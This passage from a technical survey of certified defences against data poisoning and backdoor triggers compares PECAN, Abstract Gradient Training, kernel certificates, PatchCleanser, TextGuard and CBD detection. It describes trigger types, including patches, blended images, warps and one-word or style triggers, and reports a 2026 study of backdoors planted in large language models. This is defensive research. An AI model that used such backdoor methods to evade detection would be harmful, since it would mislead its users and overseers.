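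Sosnin and colleagues tested this on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, by training a network to separate normal scans from abnormal ones. They first trained it without scans of the rarest disease, using a procedure that makes it less sensitive to small input changes. They then fine-tuned only its later, fully connected layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. The certificate covers poison only in these new scans, so it holds only if the earlier training data is clean.

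The trigger was the main obstacle to certification. Even without poisoning, allowing each pixel of the test scan to change by 0.009, or about two grey levels, reduced certified accuracy to below 50%, and poisoning lowered it further. BagFlip's results on photographs showed the same pattern. A more precise check at test time could improve certified accuracy on OCTMNIST without changing the training bounds.

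Sosnin and colleagues compared their method, Abstract Gradient Training, with deep partition aggregation on MNIST, against an attacker who changes only labels and uses no trigger. Abstract Gradient Training never certified more than deep partition aggregation, but it uses one model instead of 3,000 and typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

### Very wide networks as kernel machines

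A third method avoids following the training steps. As a network's layers become wider, its training becomes easier to describe mathematically. In the limit of infinite width, and with a suitable loss function, the network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares each input with the training examples. Its score for a test input t is

Σ yᵢ · αᵢ · Qₜᵢ, summed over the labelled training examples i

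where yᵢ is the example's label (1 or −1) and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a fixed limit. Qₜᵢ measures how similar the network's architecture makes t and example i. This similarity measure is the neural tangent kernel, and it can be calculated without training a network.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use this formula to turn certification into a single optimization problem:

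1. Calculate how far the attacker can raise or lower each similarity.
2. Write down the mathematical conditions that the weights satisfy after training. This replaces the training run with a list of constraints.
3. Have a solver search for the similarities and weights that push the score furthest towards the other label. If the score keeps its sign, the prediction is certified.

A trigger changes only the similarities between the test input and the training examples, so the defender covers it by widening the ranges of those similarities. The second step needs two binary variables for each labelled example, which limits the method to small labelled sets.

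#### Which results include a changed test input

Gosch and colleagues mainly tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph. These networks learn from the few labelled nodes and from the features of the unlabelled ones. The experiments cover four settings.

| Setting | Nodes the attacker may alter during training | Can the attacker change the test node? |
|---|---|---|
| Poison labelled | Labelled | No |
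| Poison unlabelled | Unlabelled | Only if it is among the altered nodes |
| Backdoor labelled | Labelled | Yes |
| Backdoor unlabelled | Unlabelled | Yes |

Only the two backdoor settings give a joint certificate for a test node that arrives after training. The attacker may change features by a limited amount but cannot change labels or links. The defender must know which nodes could be altered, so a certificate for 10% of the nodes covers one specific 10%, whereas BagFlip and PECAN cover any set of altered examples within the budget.

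In one experiment, the graph contained two classes of research papers, with 20 labelled nodes and 1,215 unlabelled ones. When the attacker could alter the test node and 10% of the unlabelled nodes, most graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignored the links, even though the ordinary network never trains on unlabelled nodes and so could not be affected by the poison. The graph networks probably did better because they also use the features of neighbouring nodes, most of which the attacker could not change.

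These results are for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, the output of a real network of width h differs from that of an infinitely wide one by at most an amount proportional to ln h / √h. This bound shrinks slowly, falling by a factor of about 16 when the width increases from 1,000 to a million.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kernel approach for changed labels. It finds the exact number of label changes a prediction can withstand, but covers only the training data. No certificate in this group covers both changed labels and a trigger.

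### What knowledge of the training procedure gains

Rose and Oprea call such methods "learner-specific defenses". The table compares the three that can cover a trigger with PECAN.

| | FullCert | Abstract Gradient Training | Kernel method | PECAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the attacker may alter | All | n in each batch | A known set of suspect nodes | Any, up to a fixed number |
| Change to each example | Small | Small, or arbitrary if gradients have a limit | Small | Arbitrary |
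| Changed labels | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models needed | 1 | 1 | 1, infinitely wide | 50 to 3,000 in the experiments |

Bounds carried through training apply to one exact training procedure. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the starting parameters and data order are fixed, and that each poisoned example replaces the original in the same batch. A different random seed requires a new proof. Insertions are harder to handle because one extra file can change how a seeded shuffle divides the whole dataset into batches. PECAN also needs repeatable training, but its poisoning proof works with any training algorithm, and its hash function keeps an inserted file from affecting more than one part of the dataset.

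Sosnin and colleagues also compute an exact answer by writing the entire training run and the final test as one optimization problem. This avoids the looseness of intervals, but it takes so much computation that they could solve it only for small linear models.

These restrictions let the proof use the fact that small changes to the data usually have small effects. A voting method that allows arbitrary changes certifies nothing if the attacker may alter every labelled example. Gosch and colleagues still certified predictions in that case, as long as each change was small.

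The gain is easiest to measure for changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses very wide networks in which the weight of each training example in a prediction does not depend on the labels. This holds for networks trained to minimize squared error, and for the support vector machine version if the limit on the weights αᵢ is low enough that every weight equals it. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is then to flip the labels that support the prediction most, so the defender can count how many flips it takes. With ten parts on CIFAR10, an ensemble of the squared-error networks had a median radius of 219 changed labels among correctly classified images, while a proof that only counts votes could certify at most five. A single network of the support vector machine type, trained on all the data, certified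 some predictions against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. These figures assume that the images are clean.

Abstract Gradient Training could strengthen PECAN in a similar way, because it can bound how one network responds to a few poisoned examples and a trigger together. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with partitioning, and the 2026 paper on label poisoning does this for changed labels, but neither tested the combination against a trigger.

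## How certified trigger sizes compare with the patches and phrases used in attacks

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing a greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of L2 length 1. A colour pixel has three values, so changing it from black to white has length √3, or about 1.73. The L2 length of a patch is at most the square root of the number of values it changes.

| Trigger | Values changed | Largest L2 length |
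|---|---|---|
| One grey pixel | 1 | 1 |
| One colour pixel | 3 | 1.73 |
| 4 × 4 patch on a grey image | 16 | 4 |
| 5 × 5 patch on a colour image | 75 | 8.7 |
| 8 × 8 patch on a colour image | 192 | 13.9 |

A white patch on a mid-grey background has half the maximum length. But most of an MNIST image is black, so a white 4 × 4 patch near the edge has the maximum length of 4.

The joint certificates tested so far cover much smaller triggers than those used in attacks. BagFlip's backdoor experiments and PECAN's main experiments allowed one changed feature. Rose and Oprea used an L2 budget of 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR10, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* used 0.2 in one MNIST experiment. The table shows how much of a patch each budget covers.

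| Joint certificate | Trigger budget | Largest covered change to a patch |
|---|---|---|
| BagFlip, PECAN | One feature | One of the 16 values in a 4 × 4 grey patch, or one of the 192 in an 8 × 8 colour patch |
| Rose and Oprea, MNIST | L2 of 1 | All pixels of a 4 × 4 patch, by 64 of 256 grey levels each |
| Rose and Oprea, CIFAR10 | L2 of 0.5 | All values of an 8 × 8 patch, by 9 levels each |
| DP-SGD with noisy images, MNIST | L2 of 0.2 | All pixels of a 4 × 4 patch, by 13 levels each |

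FPA comes closest to covering a real patch. It certified 41% of CIFAR10 test images against 25 changed pixels, which is enough for a 5 × 5 patch that always appears in the same place but not for an 8 × 8 patch, which has 64 pixels.

Poisoning rates differ as well. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that tests most commonly used rates of 1% and 5%, whereas PECAN's CIFAR10 certificates cover rates only up to 0.05%.

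### Why noise that hides a patch also hides the object

Suppose a method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the test image, there are two labels, and no training data is poisoned. To certify a trigger of length L, the winning label must get more than Φ(L/σ) of the vote. If it gets 99%, σ must be at least L/2.33, which is 1.7 for the 4 × 4 grey patch and 6.0 for the 8 × 8 colour patch. For the colour patch, the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value is six times the difference between black and white.

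Noise this strong also hides the object, because Gaussian noise makes any two images the same L2 distance apart equally hard to distinguish. The stroke that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 may consist of 16 white pixels, which gives it an L2 length of 4, the same as the patch. No method can then certify the correct label for both digits with an L2 budget of 4.

Flipping pixels at random leads to the same problem. By BagFlip's formulas, certifying a 16-pixel trigger on black-and-white digits with 1,000 models would require flipping more than a third of all pixels. At 37.5%, the winning label would still need about 97.7% of the vote, even with no poisoning.

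Methods designed for patches avoid some of this because all the changed pixels lie in one small square. They can mask that square and leave the rest of the image visible.

### Certified accuracy against patches without poisoning

Any joint certificate also covers the case where no training data is poisoned, so a method's joint certified accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy it could certify against the same trigger alone.

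Published results for patches without poisoning give a rough upper limit for joint methods, because they come from single models trained on complete, clean datasets, while a joint method usually has to divide the data or add noise to it. Another kind of model might exceed this limit, which is practical rather than mathematical.

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence that works with any image classifier, classifies an image as follows:

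1. Cover the image with a square mask at each of several positions and classify every masked copy. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add a second mask at every position in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The masks are large and close enough together for at least one to hide the whole patch. The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong minority label then fails the second step, because one of the masks added in that step hides the patch. If the majority label is wrong, the classifier still gives the correct label under the mask that hides the patch, and that label passes the second step.

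A mask can also cover the details that distinguish one class from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs in 43 classes, with 5 × 5 patches on 32 × 32 images, or 2.4% of the image. The defense used 9 × 9 masks at 36 positions. With a normally trained network, the error rate was about 3% under a single mask near the border, but between 50% and 59% under each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed certification, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask covers the digits.

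They then trained the network on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0% for their best network, while ordinary accuracy with the defence fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The table compares these results with those of PatchGuard++, the masking method that PECAN used for patches. PatchGuard++ has the easier task, since it only has to return the correct label or raise an alert.

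| Defence | Images | Patch area | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ (2021) | ImageNet | 2% | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| PatchGuard++ (2021) | CIFAR10 | 2.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Road signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks (2026) | Road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Larger patches need larger masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the certified accuracy of one masking-based detector falls significantly as the patch grows. An 8 × 8 patch covers 6.25% of a CIFAR10 image, more than twice the area in the table.

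*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's on ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR10, using one round of masks instead of two. The masks are placed so that exactly k of them hide any given patch. If the masked copies disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. This rule appears to return the wrong label in some cases. Suppose there are 16 copies and k is 4, so the patch is visible in 12. If 11 of those 12 give the same wrong label and the other gives the correct one, the correct label appears five times in total. No label appears exactly four times, so the method returns the majority label, which is wrong. Unless the certification procedure excludes such cases, *CertMask*'s certified accuracy is not comparable with PatchCleanser's.

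PatchCleanser would suit PECAN better than PatchGuard++ does, because PatchCleanser returns a label instead of an alert. But certifying an image with 36 masks takes 666 predictions, so an ensemble of 100 networks would need 66,600 predictions per image. Splitting the 26,640 road signs into 100 parts would also leave each network about six training images per class.

### PECAN against BadNets patches

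Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on data poisoned with BadNets, which altered 0.2% of the training images but none of the labels. On CIFAR10-02, which has only airplanes and birds, the trigger was an 8 × 8 patch. On MNIST, each digit from 1 to 9 had its own 4 × 4 patch to make the model answer 0, and the patches were in various places. PECAN used 100 networks on CIFAR10-02 and 600 on MNIST.

The table gives results on test images with the trigger. Friendly Noise was the only heuristic defence in this comparison.

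| Defence | CIFAR10-02: attack success | Correct | No answer | MNIST: attack success | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 4.5% | – | 84.9% | 15.1% | – |
| Friendly Noise | 16.7% | 83.3% | – | 11.4% | 88.6% | – |
| PatchGuard++ alone | 1.6% | 0.3% | 98.1% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 94.5% |
| Deep partition aggregation | 6.2% | 24.6% | 69.2% | 0.5% | 80.9% | 18.6% |
| FPA | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
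| PECAN | 0.9% | 22.9% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 80.9% | 18.6% |

PECAN's figures for CIFAR10-02 add up to 101%, so one of them is probably a misprint.

Attack success is often low because a defence seldom makes a prediction. FPA stopped every attack by never making one. PECAN made no prediction for 77% of the triggered CIFAR10-02 images, compared with 24% of clean ones, so an attacker who only wants to disable the classifier would largely succeed. When PECAN made a prediction, it was wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 17% for Friendly Noise. But Friendly Noise made a prediction every time and classified more than three times as many images correctly.

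The abstention rate is high because the certificate requires a large vote margin. Altering 0.2% of CIFAR10-02 means changing 20 images, which PECAN counts as 40 insertions and deletions. The winning class's certified votes must then outnumber all other votes by at least 80, so at least 90 of the 100 networks must cast certified votes for it. On MNIST, the winning class needs 540 of 600, which is also 90%.

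On CIFAR10-02, deep partition aggregation misclassified 6.2% of triggered images and 6.6% of clean ones, so the trigger may not have caused the errors. The comparison is approximate because the two test sets may contain different mixes of classes.

FPA did badly because the patches covered too many pixels. On CIFAR10-02, each of its 256 models received only four pixels per image. On MNIST, it had 56 models and could certify at most 28 altered positions, while nine non-overlapping patches cover 144.

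#### What the MNIST setting does to the guarantee

PECAN and deep partition aggregation have identical results on MNIST because Zhang and colleagues set PatchGuard++'s confidence threshold to 1, which switches off its alerts. But PatchGuard++'s proof also depends on that threshold, because it requires every masked prediction to have confidence above it and give the same label.

Raising the threshold therefore makes the proof harder. On CIFAR10, Xiang and Mittal found that certified accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.9% when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8. At 1, the proof fails for almost every image. If PECAN had required this proof from each network, nearly every network would have abstained. PECAN's results can match those of deep partition aggregation only if it counted a network as certified whenever there was no alert.

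The MNIST certificates therefore cover only the poisoning half of the joint guarantee. The 0.5% attack success rate was measured with nine particular patches, and another patch of the same size might succeed more often. If PECAN applied the same rule on CIFAR10-02, where the threshold was 0.99, those results would also be measurements rather than guarantees. A patch could then change a network's vote without an alert, as long as the network classified no masked copy differently with more than 99% confidence.

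Zhang and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the largest difference between accuracy and attack success, which a defender who has not seen the attack cannot do.

### PECAN against a malware trigger

The malware experiment tests the joint guarantee properly because CROWN-IBP checks every network for all changes within the trigger budget. Zhang and colleagues used Severi and colleagues' attack to add a three-feature trigger to 600 (0.1%) of EMBER's 600,000 training files. PECAN and deep partition aggregation each used 3,000 networks, with about 200 training files per network. The first three columns of figures are for malicious test files with the trigger.

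| Defence | Attack success | Correct | No answer | Correct on clean test files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Isolation Forest (best heuristic) | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% |
| CROWN-IBP, one network | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Deep partition aggregation | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| FPA | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
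| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% |

A detector that gives no answer for 68% of triggered malware needs a fallback, such as a human analyst. PECAN also gave no answer for 56% of the clean test files, so the analyst would have to examine a lot of harmless software.

The 2.2% "attack success" in PECAN's row counts ordinary mistakes, not successful attacks in the strict sense. A joint certificate implies that the same poisoned ensemble gives the same label with and without the trigger, so if PECAN certified the wrong label for a triggered file, it would also have misclassified the file without the trigger. The column must include such mistakes because the figures in each row add up to about 100%.

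Forcing PECAN to answer every time removes the guarantee and raises its error rate to 25.5%. That is slightly lower than the error rate with Isolation Forest, which filters out unusual training files, but the Isolation Forest figure has a standard error of 8.7 percentage points. Isolation Forest discarded 73,961 training files, only 146 of which were poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller triggers, again with 0.1% poisoning.

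| Features in the trigger | No defence: attack success | Deep partition aggregation: attack success | PECAN: attack success | PECAN: correct | PECAN: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 25.2% | 3.8% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 33.9% | 3.4% | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 33.9% | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% |

As the trigger grows, PECAN gives fewer answers and its share of errors falls slightly. The original attack used eight features and ten times as much poisoned data.

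FPA did better than PECAN against the fixed three-feature trigger, but worse when the attacker used three different triggers. FPA then had to cover nine features with 23 models, and its accuracy fell from 34% to 13%. PECAN's accuracy on the same data was 37%.

### Image triggers that a size limit describes badly

Researchers test most defences against only a narrow range of triggers. Abad and colleagues found that the two most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Most triggers were visible, and only one case involved a dynamically generated trigger.

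A blended trigger mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. Suppose an attacker mixes 10% of another picture into a CIFAR10 image, and the two pictures typically differ by 0.5 in each colour value. Each value then changes by about 0.05, so the trigger's L2 length is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. A feature-flip budget would have to allow changes to all 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 would cover this trigger only if the attacker mixed in less than 2% of the second picture.

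Warping attacks such as WaNet bend each image slightly and in a different way. Even a tiny shift can have a large L2 length. Moving a white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels completely, which gives an L2 length of 6.3. Adding noise can still stop these attacks in practice. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) took a majority vote over the classifications of 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and WaNet's success rate dropped quickly with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. No certificate covers this result, because the warp's L2 length is much larger than the noise can provably protect against.

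Some physical triggers fit inside a small square, and others do not. A patch certificate covers a sticker on a road sign whatever the sticker shows, so it still holds if lighting or print quality changes within the square. It does not cover shadows or reflections outside the square. A square large enough to hide a pair of sunglasses would also hide much of the face. The road-sign experiments used only digital patches.

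### Words, sentences and rules

A text trigger can be a single word. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) inserted the nonsense word "cf" into film reviews. The attack reached 100% success with fewer than 300 poisoned reviews out of about 60,600 when they also changed the labels, but needed almost 3,000 when they left the labels unchanged. TextGuard's certificate for clean-label attacks covers a one-word trigger no matter how many reviews contain it, though it certified only 64% of the texts in TextGuard's own test.

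Gupta and Krishna also tried deep partition aggregation. With 100 models, attack success on film reviews fell from 100% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 88%.

Longer triggers quickly exceed what TextGuard can certify. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to respond only when an input contained every string in a secret set of one to ten. Even if each string is a single word, TextGuard would need at least 20 word groups to cover ten of them, and it would need as many for a trigger sentence with ten distinct words. With texts as short as those in TextGuard's most detailed experiment, most of these groups would get one word or none.

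Some triggers are properties of the whole text. Kaneko tested three published attacks of this kind on the same language models, using 10,000 triggered training examples each.

| Trigger | Fires on triggered text | Fires on other text |
|---|---|---|
| A particular grammatical structure | 84% | 12% |
| A particular writing style | 76% | 18% |
| A statistical pattern of word choices | 89% | 9% |

Changing only the word order would not affect TextGuard, because it sorts the words. But rewriting a sentence in another structure or style usually adds some words and removes others. How many words change depends on the sentence, so a fixed limit on changed words does not describe the attack well.

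Each of these triggers is a rule that can produce any number of different inputs. A joint certificate covers every input within the trigger budget, so the difficulty is how much each input has to change, not how many inputs there are. Some inputs may satisfy the rule without editing, such as a message the sender would have written in the trigger style anyway. The attacker then needs only the poisoned training data, and a training-only certificate is enough.

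Kaneko proves a different kind of limit on such rules. It applies to attackers who can pass information about the rule to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples produces a model that recognises triggers, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a model of the rule. The defender can therefore learn any rule that this kind of poisoning can install.

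In one experiment, the rule depended on whether the number at a secret position in a list of 16 was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, the attacker's and defender's models were both about 50% accurate, which is chance. The theorem does not certify any prediction, and the defender must first obtain labelled examples of the trigger.

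### Certified detection of a backdoored model

CBD, a method by Xiang and colleagues, inspects a trained classifier instead of certifying its predictions. The defender has no access to the training data. The attacker may have controlled the training, a case the joint certificates do not cover. CBD assumes one trigger and one target label.

The method takes one image from each class, adds Gaussian noise many times and records how often the model predicts each label. It averages each label's share over the images and keeps the largest average. With four classes and a clean model, most noisy copies keep their own label, so the result is close to 0.25. If a backdoor pulls 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes into the target class, the target's average share becomes (3 × 0.4 + 1) / 4, or 0.55.

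To decide what counts as suspiciously high, the defender trains a set of models on a small clean dataset and computes the same number for each. CBD raises an alarm if the inspected model's number exceeds nearly all of theirs. Let s be the resulting threshold, Δ the greatest L2 length of the trigger on the chosen images, and π the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still get the target label. CBD is certain to detect the backdoor if

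Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

This detection guarantee uses the same bound as randomized smoothing, but here stability under noise makes the attack easier to detect. If the target label survives noise around the triggered image, it must also appear often around the nearby clean image. Small, robust triggers are therefore the easiest to detect with a guarantee. With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, a trigger with π = 0.95 is guaranteed to be detected up to a length of 1.9, and one with π = 0.7 up to 0.78.

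The table shows the share of backdoored models that CBD detected and, in brackets, the share that the theorem guaranteed it would detect. Each entry in the last three rows is based on 20 models.

| Trigger | Road signs | House numbers | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, L2 length up to 0.75 | 100% (98%) | 100% (84%) | 98% (98%) |
| BadNets patch | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
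| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |

For the last three triggers, CBD also raised false alarms on 25% of clean CIFAR10 models, but on no clean models for the other two datasets. Its upper bound on false alarms assumes that the defender's own models tend to score higher than clean models trained on more data. CBD could not detect or certify WaNet's warps.

The absence of an alarm rules out only backdoors that satisfy the inequality, and the defender does not know Δ or π, so the model may still have a backdoor. The defender also can't tell from an alarm which predictions are safe.

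Xiang and colleagues suggest that combining detection with certified training might one day cover all attacks, with CBD detecting strong backdoors and the training method disabling weak ones. Large patches are a problem for both methods. With the values in the example above, CBD would need noise with σ above 7 to guarantee detection of an 8 × 8 colour patch of length 13.9. At very high noise levels, even a clean model may give nearly all the noisy copies the same label, and CBD could no longer distinguish it from a backdoored one.
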